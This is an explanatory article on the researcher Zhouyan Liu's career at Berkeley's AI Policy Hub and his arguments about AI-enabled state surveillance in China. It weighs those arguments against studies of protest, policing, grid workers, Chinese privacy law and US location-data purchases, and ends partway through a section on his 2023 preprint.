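# Zhouyan Liu's career and his research on AI and state surveillance in China

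## From journalism in China to the AI Policy Hub at Berkeley

Zhouyan Liu is a researcher from China who has studied how governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch their citizens. He was a reporter for a Chinese magazine and worked briefly at a technology company in China before he became a master's student at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2022–23 he was one of the first six fellows of the AI Policy Hub, a Berkeley programme that trained graduate students to do research on AI policy. Early in the fellowship he argued in an interview that surveillance technology lets authoritarian states rely less on their police. His report on scientists who help governments monitor public opinion came out in September 2023.

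His public record consists of only the 2023 report, the interview, and a few notices from Berkeley. The report is a preprint, a paper that its author posts publicly before, or without, journal review. Almost everything known about his life before Berkeley comes from two sentences in the interview.

### Digital surveillance and public opinion monitoring

Liu uses the terms "surveillance" and "digital surveillance" throughout his work. Digital surveillance is the collection and analysis of data about people through cameras, phones, online platforms and official databases. Surveillance in general is much older and broader. *Surveillance*, an encyclopedia entry by four anthropologists (Peacock, Bruun et al., 2023), defines it as "watching over through human and/or non-human technologies for an intended purpose". This includes a neighbour who watches the family upstairs for the local authorities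 without digital tools. Liu discusses both kinds because he thinks digital surveillance becomes most useful to an authoritarian government when it works together with local, informal control.

The subject was topical when Liu took it up. In an interview for the China Media Project's *The State of Surveillance in China* (November 2022), the Wall Street Journal reporter Josh Chin said he and a colleague came to write a book on it after noticing, in 2017, heavy investment in Chinese AI startups that did brisk business selling facial-recognition systems to police. Chin came to think that the Communist Party was using data and AI to build a nimbler form of authoritarian rule.

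Public opinion monitoring is the tracking and analysis of what people say, chiefly online, so that a government can respond to it, steer it or suppress it. It overlaps with digital surveillance. Software that sorts social media posts by their attitude to the government is an example of both, but a camera at a railway station is only surveillance, because it records where people go and not what they think. The term also covers some harmless activity, such as a city reading complaints about its buses and changing the timetable. *From Surveillance to Empowerment*, Liu's preprint of September 2023, is about the harmful uses, in which governments watch citizens and manipulate what they think.

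### Before Berkeley

The interview is ExecutiveBiz's *AI Researcher Zhouyan Liu on Automated Technology Misuse, Digital Surveillance*. ExecutiveBiz belongs to Executive Mosaic, a media and events company that serves US federal contractors, which makes it a slightly unusual outlet for a student's account of authoritarian politics. The interview is undated, but its author, Charles Lyons-Burt, wrote that Liu had "recently begun" at the Hub, which suggests autumn 2022 or soon after.

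Liu told Lyons-Burt that he had been a reporter before coming to Berkeley, working first for a Chinese magazine and then briefly for a technology company in China. He did not name either employer, give dates, or say what he had reported on or what he did at the company. He mentioned both jobs when asked how private firms misuse AI, then immediately turned to social media and Amazon. His career may have led him from working under censorship to studying it, but he did not say so.

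Searching for his name is not a safe way to fill the gap, because "Zhouyan Liu" in Latin letters can stand for several Chinese names, and a byline or staff page with that spelling may well belong to someone else.

CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort*, posted on 2 September 2022, lists five doctoral students and one master's student, "Zhouyan Lin". "Lin" is almost certainly a misprint, because when CITRIS reported on the same six fellows the following year, it changed that name to "Zhouyan Liu" and left the other five the same. ExecutiveBiz also used the spelling "Liu".

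CITRIS called Liu a master's student but did not name his degree or department. Liu said he came "from the social sciences side", while some of the other fellows were more technical. That would fit several Berkeley programmes, and there is no confirmed record of which one he attended or where he studied before.

### The AI Policy Hub

The AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) and the CITRIS Policy Lab set up the Hub, which CITRIS announced on 15 March 2022. CITRIS is a research institute that spans four University of California campuses, and the Policy Lab is its technology policy group. The Hub was meant to train graduate students from different disciplines to develop rules and policies for AI, and the first group was due to start in the autumn.

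The directors of the two founding centres, Brandie Nonnecke of the CITRIS Policy Lab and Jessica Newman of the AI Security Initiative, served as co-directors. The CITRIS Policy Lab's *Tech Policy Summit Speaker Headshots Bios* (2024) still lists Newman as director of the AI Security Initiative. Nonnecke has since become senior director of policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brandie Nonnecke*.

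The money came at least partly from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* dates this support to 2022, the year the Hub launched. The Future of Life Institute's grant record, *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), lists $600,000. If that sum covered all the fellows the Hub ever had, it would come to about $33,000 each, before any spending on staff and events.

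Fellows received mentoring from faculty and staff, practical training and introductions to policymakers, and they presented their research at a public symposium. Eleven Berkeley faculty members advised fellows over the life of the programme. There is no record of which of them, if any, advised Liu in particular.

The Hub took six fellows a year for three years. The fellows in the second cohort, in 2023–24, were all doctoral students, five of them from the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences. The third cohort, in 2024–25, had four doctoral students, one master's student and one law student. Liu was one of only two master's students among the 18 fellows. Because a master's degree is shorter than a doctorate, a year at the Hub would have been a large part of his time at Berkeley.

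The third cohort presented its research on 22 April 2025, at an event described in the CITRIS Policy Lab's *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance*. CITRIS still counted three cohorts when it looked back on the programme in March 2026, so no fourth had followed.

### The other five fellows

Liu's cohort was a mixed group, and its subjects had little in common beyond AI and policy.

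Alexander Asemota works on how to explain an algorithm's decision to the person it affects. One method, the counterfactual explanation, tells a rejected applicant what small change would have produced a different decision, but that change may be impossible. Asemota and Hooker (2024) tested this in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, using US income data and a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They found that 84 per cent of an ordinary method's suggestions altered something they counted as fixed, such as nationality or marital status. Their own method favours changes similar to those people go through over time, which the researchers had to simulate for this test. It made no suggestions that altered fixed characteristics, but it left 22 per cent of people without a suggestion that would have changed the prediction, compared with 2 per cent for the ordinary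 method.

Micah Carroll studied recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a social media feed. CITRIS reported on research by Carroll and colleagues in which some of these systems shifted users' preferences instead of just serving them. According to a profile by MATS, an AI safety training programme, Carroll is now on OpenAI's safety team and on leave from a doctorate at Berkeley.

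Angela Jin studied software that produces evidence for criminal trials, such as programs that analyse mixtures of DNA from several people. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022), which Jin worked on, proposed a test that defence lawyers could demand to check whether the software works on cases like the defendant's. Its example was a Hasidic man in New York whose conviction relied heavily on a DNA program that nobody had tested on a population as genetically insulated as his. The Hub supported Jin's follow-up project to try the idea on DNA software and ask defence lawyers what they needed. Jin and Niloufar Salehi later published a paper on the difficulties public defenders face in challenging AI in court.

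Zoe Kahn, a doctoral student at the School of Information with a first degree in sociology, worked on data privacy and digital aid programmes in rural Togo. Cedric Whitney asked when and how someone should have to delete or retrain an AI system. IAPP's *Cedric Whitney*, a speaker profile from a privacy professionals' association, calls this policy "algorithmic destruction". MINT Research's *Cedric Whitney* describes his dissertation as being about two techniques meant to protect privacy: synthetic data, which stands in for records of real people, and machine unlearning, an attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

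Kahn and Whitney came closest to Liu's interests, since both dealt with control over personal data. Liu's project was the only one of the six about authoritarian rule. There is no sign that he wrote anything with the others in his cohort. He does not appear on Kahn's or Jin's publication lists, and he is the sole author of the 2023 preprint.

### Liu's plans and the first symposium

Liu told ExecutiveBiz that during the fellowship he planned to write a "peer review-style article on digital surveillance", presumably for an academic journal. He also planned to produce policy recommendations, or something else that the public or policymakers could use.

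The policy work was standard for the programme, since CITRIS had said in its September 2022 notice that all six students would develop policy recommendations on a specialised topic. The academic article looks more like Liu's own ambition. There is no record of a published article by him on digital surveillance, so the interview remains the only public statement of the argument it would presumably have made. The September 2023 preprint, which ends in recommendations, may be the policy work, but its subject is narrower than the one he described to Lyons-Burt, and its public listing does not mention the Hub.

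The fellowship year had ended by the time of the preprint. It closed with the Hub's first research symposium on 20 April 2023, which Nonnecke and Newman moderated. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium*, posted on 1 June 2023, lists Liu among the six fellows who presented. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Pamela Samuelson, a Berkeley law professor, gave the opening and closing keynotes. Newman described the Hub's mission as building a research community that studies what AI is doing now, from technical, legal and political angles among others, while looking far enough ahead that policies are not out of date when they take effect.

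CITRIS named the speakers but not the titles of their talks, so Liu may have presented the surveillance argument, an early version of the work on public opinion research, or something else. The symposium is his last documented appearance at Berkeley, and the preprint five months later is the last item that can plausibly be tied to him. It is unknown what position he holds now, whether he finished the master's degree, and whether he continued in research or returned to journalism.

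## His argument that surveillance lets authoritarian states rely less on police

In the interview with ExecutiveBiz, Liu called digital surveillance his main concern about AI. His argument has four steps:

1. An authoritarian government needs a strong police force to put down protests.
2. A strong police force is dangerous to the people in power, because it could take over from them.
3. AI surveillance offers an alternative if the government combines it with informal political control, such as local governance.
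4. A government that does this might be able to suppress protest without keeping a very strong formal police force.

Liu worried that technology could in this way give authoritarian states "a second life". He cited no studies.

Supporting Liu's conclusion requires evidence that surveillance takes over work that police would otherwise do. Strictly, it also requires evidence that the police become less of a threat to the ruler as a result. Plenty of research links surveillance in China to fewer protests, but ordinary police with better tools could produce that result too.

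### The police dilemma

Liu gave East Germany as an example of a state that faced this dilemma. It is not a very good example, because the Stasi, its enormous secret police force, never overthrew the ruling party. The government fell after mass protests in 1989 that its security forces failed to stop. East Germany better illustrates how much labor it takes to watch a population by hand.

Xu (2020) had already made a similar argument in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, a study of Chinese counties. Xu wrote that modern dictatorships seldom copy the Stasi, partly because doing so takes a large bureaucracy of human agents who may themselves threaten the dictator. Digital surveillance needs fewer agents. Xu expected it to make rulers less dependent on military and paramilitary forces, and so less exposed to a military takeover, but left this for future research to test. Liu's argument differs mainly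 in that it treats the police as the danger and adds informal control.

China may have dealt with the dilemma in another way. Weber (2025) reports in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that the political scientist Minxin Pei thinks the Communist Party deliberately keeps several rival security and intelligence agencies, so that it can play them off against each other and need not trust any one of them. This requires many people but not AI. Pei told China Books Review (2024) that the party learned to value preventive repression after the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and spent the next 30 years getting better at it. His interviewer remarked that China's coercive apparatus is small compared with those of some other countries. If so, party organisation may explain much of the difference.

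This also limits where Liu's argument applies. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) attributes China's strength to Leninist organisation combined with advanced technology, and predicts that other authoritarian governments will not get the same results just by buying Chinese equipment. Liu spoke of authoritarian states in general, but a government without a disciplined local organisation lacks part of what he described.

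### Grid workers and informal control

Liu did not say what informal control looks like in practice. In China, the obvious candidates are grid workers, who each watch an assigned block of a neighbourhood and report incidents to local authorities. They are typically paid, according to China Media Project, and upload their reports in real time through a dedicated app.

*Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo 2024) draws on fieldwork in Shaanxi province to describe grid workers and others with similar jobs. Some watch migrant workers, and some watch people who have left prison or taken part in protests. Local police often train them, but they are not formal government employees, and their pay depends on a penalty system. In many of the neighbourhoods Guo learned about, workers get a monthly score out of ten. They lose one point for failing to visit people on the list of potential troublemakers, and between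 two and five for failing to stop a complaint from growing into collective action.

So this control is "informal" only in that it sits outside the police and the regular civil service. That may be enough for Liu's argument, because unarmed workers who each know one block are in no position to seize power, however many there are.

Street-level agents may, however, neglect the job, a problem Liu did not raise. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, argues that they often lack the motivation to step into risky situations or the capacity to get through tedious ones. Chinese cities have responded by monitoring the agents. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, a summary of the research from Brown's Population Studies and Training Center, describes grid workers who must carry phones that track their movements and upload live photos to prove they are on patrol.

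Zhang and his team used 51,611 government procurement contracts to identify cities that digitally monitored their grid workers, and found a statistically significant fall in protests in those cities. This is the closest the research comes to testing the combination Liu had in mind. It suggests that he was right to pair technology with local control, though the technology works partly by keeping the local workers honest. The finding does not show that those cities needed fewer police.

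### The information problem

Liu had another reason to think that technology helps authoritarian governments. In classical theory, he said, they are poorly informed because they lack the elections and free media from which democratic governments learn what people like and dislike. But people now leave digital records of what they say, buy and do, and of where they travel. Liu thought an authoritarian government could collect these records with few legal restrictions and use them to make up for the missing information.

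He conflated knowing what the public wants here with knowing which individuals oppose the government. Elections reveal what the public wants, but not who opposes the government, because ballots are secret. A government could become very good at finding its opponents and still not know what everyone else thinks.

Xu argued that a government that cannot tell its radical opponents from the moderate ones has to buy off the moderates with welfare and public services that benefit everybody. Once surveillance lets it identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper. Xu therefore predicted more targeted arrests and less generous public spending. If governments instead used surveillance mainly to learn what people want, welfare spending should rise where unrest is likely.

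To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that reached different places at different times. Its first phase, finished in 2005, consisted mostly of population databases, identity checks at places such as hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures completed it on time and about 280 completed it later. A further phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared changes in spending and arrests in places that had each system with changes in places that did not yet have it.

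In the camera pilots, political arrests rose by about 0.1 per county per year. The average was 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in places that had completed the first phase. The number of hospital beds also grew more slowly in the camera pilots, which ended up with 2.4 per cent fewer beds than they would otherwise have had. Xu could not rule out that officials also used the data to direct benefits to particular people.

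This supports Liu's worry but does not fully support his reasoning. Surveillance seems to have given local governments the kind of information a secret police force collects, and there is little sign that they used it in place of elections.

It is also unclear whether party leaders can trust the information they receive. Weber thinks they value camera data because local officials have had no chance to slant it. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) are more sceptical in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They argue that frightened citizens hide their opinions, and that local officials under-report unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. These points can both hold, because live video of a street is harder to falsify than a grid worker's report but shows much less about what people think.

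### Surveillance and protest

The evidence that surveillance reduces protest is fairly strong. The best-known study, *AI-tocracy*, by the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), combined 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government procurement contracts. About 28,000 of those contracts were between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

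Unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, and purchases jumped in the quarter after an episode, so the researchers could not just compare cities that had bought it with cities that had not. Instead they used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what software the police already own. Weather that favoured protest led to more unrest, but the increase was smaller in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in a place's stock of the technology cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, or by half when police had bought cameras along with it. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no such difference, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects better-run cities.

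Cameras without facial recognition did not suppress unrest in this study. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper listed for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, helps to explain why. The researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 locations, and matched them with 136,330 protests. Cameras reduced protest in the most heavily watched spots, but only within about 200 metres. Some protests may have just moved a block or two away. A city's overall number of cameras had no reliable effect on its number of protests. Facial recognition was associated with clearly fewer protests, especially in cities with many cameras. The researchers suggest that it lets the authorities identify organisers and get to them before a protest grows.

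This paper's authorship is unconfirmed, but nothing connects it to Liu. Han Zhang is a more likely author. According to his Brown University faculty profile, he builds datasets of Chinese protests and of camera density from street-view images.

Guo found that both human and digital surveillance reduced the number of protests, but only a greater presence of human agents made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest. Guo suggests this is because agents, unlike cameras, can reassure or threaten someone in person.

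It is less clear how long the effects last. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) use two pilot projects in China to argue that people comply less as they get used to surveillance and reconsider the risk of disobeying. In Xu's data, the gap in political arrests between pilot counties and other counties had closed by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

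### Whether surveillance replaces police

Unlike the protest results, Xu's spending figures include the police, and they are evidence against Liu's argument. Counties where the first phase of Golden Shield was complete spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on public security, which covers police, prosecutors and courts. The extra money did not go on Golden Shield itself, since the central government paid for most of the system.

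Surveillance could create work for police. When someone on a blacklist of petitioners (people who take grievances to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. But the budgets Xu studied leave out the army and the paramilitary Armed Police, so the state may still have come to depend less on those forces. The spending data also end in 2007, before police had modern facial recognition.

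The best evidence for Liu's argument is a secondary result from Beraja and colleagues. Police departments that bought facial recognition hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. The researchers think the software replaces some patrol officers but needs desk staff to interpret its output. This is a case of technology substituting for police, and it involves the kind of AI Liu was talking about.

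This still falls short of what his argument needs, because a police force can hire fewer people in a year without getting smaller. CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* also points out that local agencies that do not spend their full budgets may have them cut, which is a reason to doubt that police forces would shrink much. Even a smaller force would not necessarily be weaker. An officer at a desk who can trace anyone in the city arguably has more power than several on patrol, including power over politicians. If the danger to a ruler comes partly from what the police know, facial recognition could make Liu's dilemma worse.

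During the pandemic, a colour-coded health app determined whether people in China could travel or enter public places. In 2022, when customers of failing rural banks in Henan province planned to travel to protest, local officials reportedly turned their codes red. Anastasopoulos and Lian reasonably use this as an example of how such systems lose public trust. It also fits Liu's argument better than any of the statistics, because officials blocked a protest by changing an entry in a database, which would once have taken a lot of police.

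Weber expects much more of this, with AI planning patrols and robots eventually making arrests. For now, robots in China can identify suspicious behaviour but cannot arrest anyone. Police there follow the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders".

Once protests become large, force still seems to matter most. Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, yet the cameras did not prevent huge protests across all 31 provinces in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. A ruler who had let the armed forces weaken because surveillance was working well would have been at serious risk of losing power.

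### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian also raise a more general objection, which they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for how suspicious someone must look before it flags them. If the threshold is low, the system flags innocent people, who may come to resent the government, and if it is high, the system misses real opponents. Because serious opponents are rare, even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people.

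Suppose, for illustration, that a city has 1,000,000 residents, 100 of whom organise protests. Its surveillance system correctly flags 99 of the organisers but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or 9,999 people, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. If the city raises the threshold for flagging someone, the system might wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of the other residents but catch only 80 organisers. There would still be about 1,000 false flags, and the system would miss 20 organisers instead of one.

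Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the point when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. If the system wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 innocent residents, the same city would have about ten false flags. But it is doubtful that anyone could predict dissent that accurately, because there are few organisers to learn from, and people who know what the system looks for can change their slang or leave their phones at home.

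The objection also applies only to searches for unknown opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising people the state already suspects. Much of what Golden Shield did with its blacklists was of this kind, and Liu's argument could hold on that basis alone.

He could also reply that the government does not need to act on every flag, because local workers can sort them. Informal control supports his argument most here. If the invented city had 1,000 grid workers, each responsible for 1,000 people, each worker would have about ten flags to check. At two hours a flag, that is half a week's work, and a worker who knows the block may see at once that someone is harmless.

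However, at least 900 of those workers would have no organiser on their block and would still have to look into about ten people each. The penalty system Guo describes gives them a reason to be heavy-handed, because they lose the most points when a complaint turns into collective action and none for bothering the wrong person. The checks would take about 20,000 hours in total, or ten people working full-time for a year, and the city would have to repeat them whenever the system produced a new batch. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that human checking creates a bottleneck, with alerts piling up until AI loses the speed that made it attractive.

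China can manage some of this because it already has the grid workers. They cost billions a year, according to Table.Media's *Gridworker* (2025), and several Chinese institutions are trying to get more out of them with AI. China Media Project describes plans by a research unit under the Jiangxi provincial government to predict incidents from the data that grid workers upload, as well as a Huawei patent for working out exactly where they took their photos. It is uncertain whether these systems will go into full use, and predictions from such reports would have the same problem with false flags.

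Relying on local workers also has a social drawback. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, ran a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. The results supported Xu's view that digital and in-person surveillance both discourage civic participation, but that digital surveillance does less damage to people's trust in each other and to the government's legitimacy because no human agent intrudes on their lives. A government loses part of this advantage when it sends neighbourhood workers to check what its digital surveillance flags.

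## His views on company data, Chinese privacy law and American surveillance

Companies already hold a great deal of data, so the governments Liu worried about do not have to collect it all themselves. In the ExecutiveBiz interview, he criticised those companies, then discussed Chinese privacy law and surveillance by the US government.

### Four criticisms of companies

Lyons-Burt asked how private companies misuse AI. Liu's answer was mostly about data, and little of what he described requires AI. He first said that social media platforms want profit and so have "a strong incentive to collect as much information as they can". He thought some of them were misusing AI, but added that this depends on what counts as misuse.

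His second complaint was about competition. His example was Amazon, which runs a marketplace for other businesses and also sells its own goods there. It can see which products are popular, make its own version and take customers from the business that had the idea. Smaller sellers don't have the data to do the same. Liu called this "a new form of monopolization". The European Commission had been investigating a similar complaint, and in December 2022 Amazon promised not to use sellers' private data in its own retail business in Europe.

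Liu also objected to companies deciding who may speak. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech only from the government, so Twitter or Facebook can delete a post or ban its author. He did not propose a solution.

Liu's most developed criticism was about the value of personal data. Users of Google or Twitter pay nothing, and the company makes money from their data. Liu doubted that this was a fair exchange, because nobody knows whether a person's information is worth $50, $10,000 or half a million dollars. He regarded data as people's property and wanted researchers to develop a way to measure its value. For now, he said, there is "a market failure, because private companies have taken advantage of citizens".

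### What personal data is worth

In economics, a market failure occurs when free exchange leaves people worse off than they could be, for example because one side lacks information or has no competitors. Liu's stated reason is about fairness, and an unfair bargain is not always a market failure. But there is a better reason implicit in his question about prices. People who sign up to a platform never see what their data is worth and can hardly guess how the company will use it later, so they cannot judge whether the service is a good deal. A method of valuing data would give them some of that information.

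Liu did not mention the main difficulty, which is that one person's data is usually worth little alone, while many people's data together is worth a lot. If a company needs records from 10,000 people to build a product worth $1 million, and it has records from 20,000, it loses nothing when one person withdraws. But if everyone withdraws, it loses the full $1 million, so each record could be valued at either nothing or $50.

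Liu's idea of a fair trade seems to call for something like the $50. No user could get that by bargaining individually, because the company can do without any one user. Users would have to negotiate as a group, or a government would have to set the price. Measuring the value of data would help with either, but would not by itself give anyone more bargaining power.

Treating data as property also raises the question of who owns it. *Authoritarian Privacy* (Jia, 2024) recounts that when Chinese regulators punished the ride-hailing company Didi in 2022, they found it had illegally collected 1.38 million pieces of information about family relationships, among other data. A record that two people are married is about both of them, so paying only the one who used the app would not compensate the other.

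China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, gives people rights over their data without making them its owners. The English text is in *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. People can generally see, copy and correct their data, and in some cases have it deleted. Article 16 rules out part of the exchange Liu described, because it bars companies from refusing to serve people who withhold their data unless the data is needed to provide the service.

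The law avoids only part of the valuation problem. Article 69 bases compensation for harm on the victim's loss or the violator's gain. If both are hard to determine, the amount depends on "practical conditions", so the judge has to answer Liu's question.

### China's 2021 data laws

Liu told Lyons-Burt that China has very strict data laws, contrary to the common misunderstanding that the government abuses technology because there are none. He said these laws primarily regulate the private sector, while the government is "separately regulated". Earlier in the interview, he had said that authoritarian states have few restrictions protecting personal data. The two statements are compatible only if the earlier one was about restrictions on the state.

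The law supports what he says about companies. They must have a clear purpose for handling personal information and collect no more than that purpose requires. They generally need consent, and separate consent for sensitive data such as faces, health records and people's movements. For a serious violation, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of its annual revenue, and bar the managers responsible from senior posts.

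Regulators have used these powers, fining Didi $1.2 billion for violations that included collecting 107 million pieces of facial recognition data and almost 12 million screenshots from users' phones. But as Jia points out, the authorities relied partly on the new law to punish conduct from before it took effect. The case is good evidence that the rules are strict for companies, but not that they restrain the officials who enforce them.

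"Separately regulated" is less accurate, because Article 33 applies the Personal Information Protection Law to state bodies too, with a short section of special provisions. These bodies may handle personal information only within their legal powers, and no more of it than their duties require. The Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021 and covers data of every kind, sets similar limits. Its Article 38 also requires state authorities to keep personal information confidential (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2021).

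The exceptions matter most for exactly the kind of surveillance Liu studied. Suppose police film a man at a demonstration:

- They do not need his consent, because Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law waives it where the data is necessary for a legal duty.
- Article 26 requires signs near cameras in public places and restricts the images to public security purposes, but police can easily treat a demonstration as a matter of public security.
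- Article 35 lets them keep the man uninformed if telling him would impede their duties.
- Article 45 then removes his right to see or copy the record.

He still has a right to have mistakes corrected, but that right is of little use if he does not know the record exists.

The penalties also differ. Under Article 68, if a state body breaks the rules, its superiors or the data regulators must order it to correct the problem and discipline the officials responsible. State bodies face no equivalent of the fine based on a company's revenue.

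For *Authoritarian Privacy*, Jia searched China's national court database in August 2023 for cases that mentioned the law. Of 165 entries, 83 were criminal, 50 were civil and one was administrative, the category for lawsuits against government agencies. The database is incomplete, so the figures are a rough guide. While the law was still a draft, the legal scholar Jamie Horsley expected lawsuits against agencies to be difficult. In DigiChina's *How will China’s Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), Horsley wrote that Chinese courts cannot hear administrative suits about national defence and are reluctant to hear those about national security. Horsley called the draft's application to all state bodies "largely aspirational", and the final law kept the draft's main exceptions for state bodies.

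Neighbourhood organisations may benefit from similar leniency. Jia describes a case in which someone accused a residents' committee in Beijing of infringing their personal information. The city's high court sided with the committee in 2023, reasoning that the Civil Code does not make people liable for handling personal information to protect the public interest. If courts generally reason this way, the informal control that Liu describes in his argument about surveillance and police also has legal protection.

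The Data Security Law further weakens his distinction between companies and government. Article 35 requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to investigate crimes or protect national security. The agencies must go through "strict approval procedures", but the article does not mention a court. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. So a strict law on companies protects people from the state only by limiting how much data companies hold and can be made to hand over.

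The law sometimes restrains officials. Jia describes local rules in Gansu and Inner Mongolia that let traffic police search drivers' phone records after an accident. In 2019 an office of the national legislature found that the rules had no legal basis, and local legislatures removed them. In Jiangxi, prosecutors got a county agriculture bureau to take down a web page that exposed the bank accounts and identity numbers of more than 1,000 farmers.

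These cases fit Jia's explanation of why an authoritarian government would want privacy law. Chinese people were angry about data theft, intrusive apps and careless officials, and the central government could gain support by protecting them. It blames criminals, greedy companies and sloppy local governments for these problems, but never the central leadership. Jia thinks this makes the government's own surveillance easier to maintain. Liu is therefore right to correct the "common misunderstanding", but strict privacy laws are not evidence of a less intrusive state.

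### Changes since 2021

The two laws do not appear to have changed since Liu spoke. NPC Observer's legislative record *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, last updated in August 2025, lists no amendment, and neither does its *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*. But amendments to the older Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised its fines and added support for AI development, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

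Most of the newer activity still concerns companies. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the authorities began a campaign against apps and businesses that collect too much data, force users to consent or rely unnecessarily on facial recognition. The government has also drafted rules for organisations that handle the data of more than 10 million people. An expert quoted in the Chinese telecommunications newspaper 人民邮电报 (*个人信息保护分层治理体系迎来制度完善*, 2026) expects the rules to cover the companies behind WeChat and Alipay, AI developers such as DeepSeek, and large banks.

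Under the draft, each of these organisations would need a supervisory committee of at least seven people, two-thirds of them outsiders. If the board ignored the committee without good reason, the committee could report it to the provincial regulator. Users who met certain conditions could have their data moved to another service within 30 working days. That is a little closer to Liu's idea of data as property, though nobody would be paid for their data.

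China also has new rules for state surveillance, so Liu's phrase "separately regulated" is more accurate now than when he used it. The State Council issued 34 articles of rules on public security cameras, which took effect in April 2025. Their stated aims are to maintain public safety and protect privacy.

In January 2026, however, the Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law. Human Rights Watch warns in *China* (2026) that the draft's stricter real-name rules would entrench surveillance. Tying more online activity to a verified identity would make company data more useful to the police, however carefully companies protected it from everyone else. As of June 2026, NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China* listed the bill as not yet enacted.

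### The comparison with the United States

Asked whether he saw similar problems in the United States, Liu said that all governments want "to collect more information and have more control". He mentioned reports of secret US operations to monitor people's mobile phones, without naming any. He saw little difference between the Chinese and American governments' intentions. He said they differ in what they can do, because democracy, the rule of law and free media protect people from abuse. He also thought surveillance cameras and police stations were more common in China. But he added that if American law has a loophole, the US government can do "very bad things" too, because it has more resources.

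The US Department of Homeland Security's use of phone location data is a good test of this. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But many apps also collect location data, which brokers sell. Agencies in the department bought this data without warrants because they believed the ruling did not cover information anyone could buy. The Wall Street Journal revealed the practice in 2020.

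In September 2023 the department's inspector general reported that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Secret Service had used such data without completing the privacy assessments that federal law required. One employee had used it to track coworkers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

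This is the loophole Liu had in mind, and it connects company data collection with government surveillance, which he treated separately. The agencies could buy the data only because companies had collected so much of it, and that collection was his first complaint about social media. A law that limited what apps may collect would also have restrained the government.

The case only partly supports his view of American restraints. The press exposed the purchases and an official watchdog investigated them, but the agencies found a way around the court's ruling and Congress did not close the loophole. China's legislature acted more decisively on the narrow matter of phone searches by traffic police, but it was correcting local rules. It is hard to imagine a Chinese newspaper exposing a secret programme of the central security agencies, or an official inspector publishing a report on how those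 agencies broke the law.

Liu's claim about intentions is harder to test. Both governments wanted to know where people were, but the American agencies used the data mainly for immigration, border and criminal investigations, whereas Chinese police also used Golden Shield to stop petitioners from travelling. The case supports Liu if he meant only that governments tend to collect whatever they can get, but it does not show that the US government would use the information as China's does if nothing stopped it.

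## The 2023 report on scientists who help monitor public opinion

Chinese privacy law restrains companies more than it restrains the state, so people who want less surveillance need another source of pressure. Liu proposed the international academic community in *From Surveillance to Empowerment*, which he posted on the preprint server SocArXiv on 7 September 2023. He thought that outsiders can hardly change an authoritarian government's domestic policies, but that this community may be able to influence the scientists the government relies on.

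The public listing gives no affiliation, but the name and subject match the Berkeley fellow's, so he very likely wrote the report. It is probably the policy work he had planned.

### Why Liu focused on scientists

Liu reasoned that authoritarian governments depend on their own scientists to develop the technology of political oppression. These scientists also belong to an international academic community, and he thought their values were often closer to that community's than to their government's. In his view, they serve the government mainly to advance their careers, so some might switch to work that protects human rights if academics abroad offered other rewards.

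The claim about careers matters most here because a foreign grant might persuade scientists to give up monitoring if they do it for their careers, but not if they believe it keeps the country stable or are afraid to refuse.

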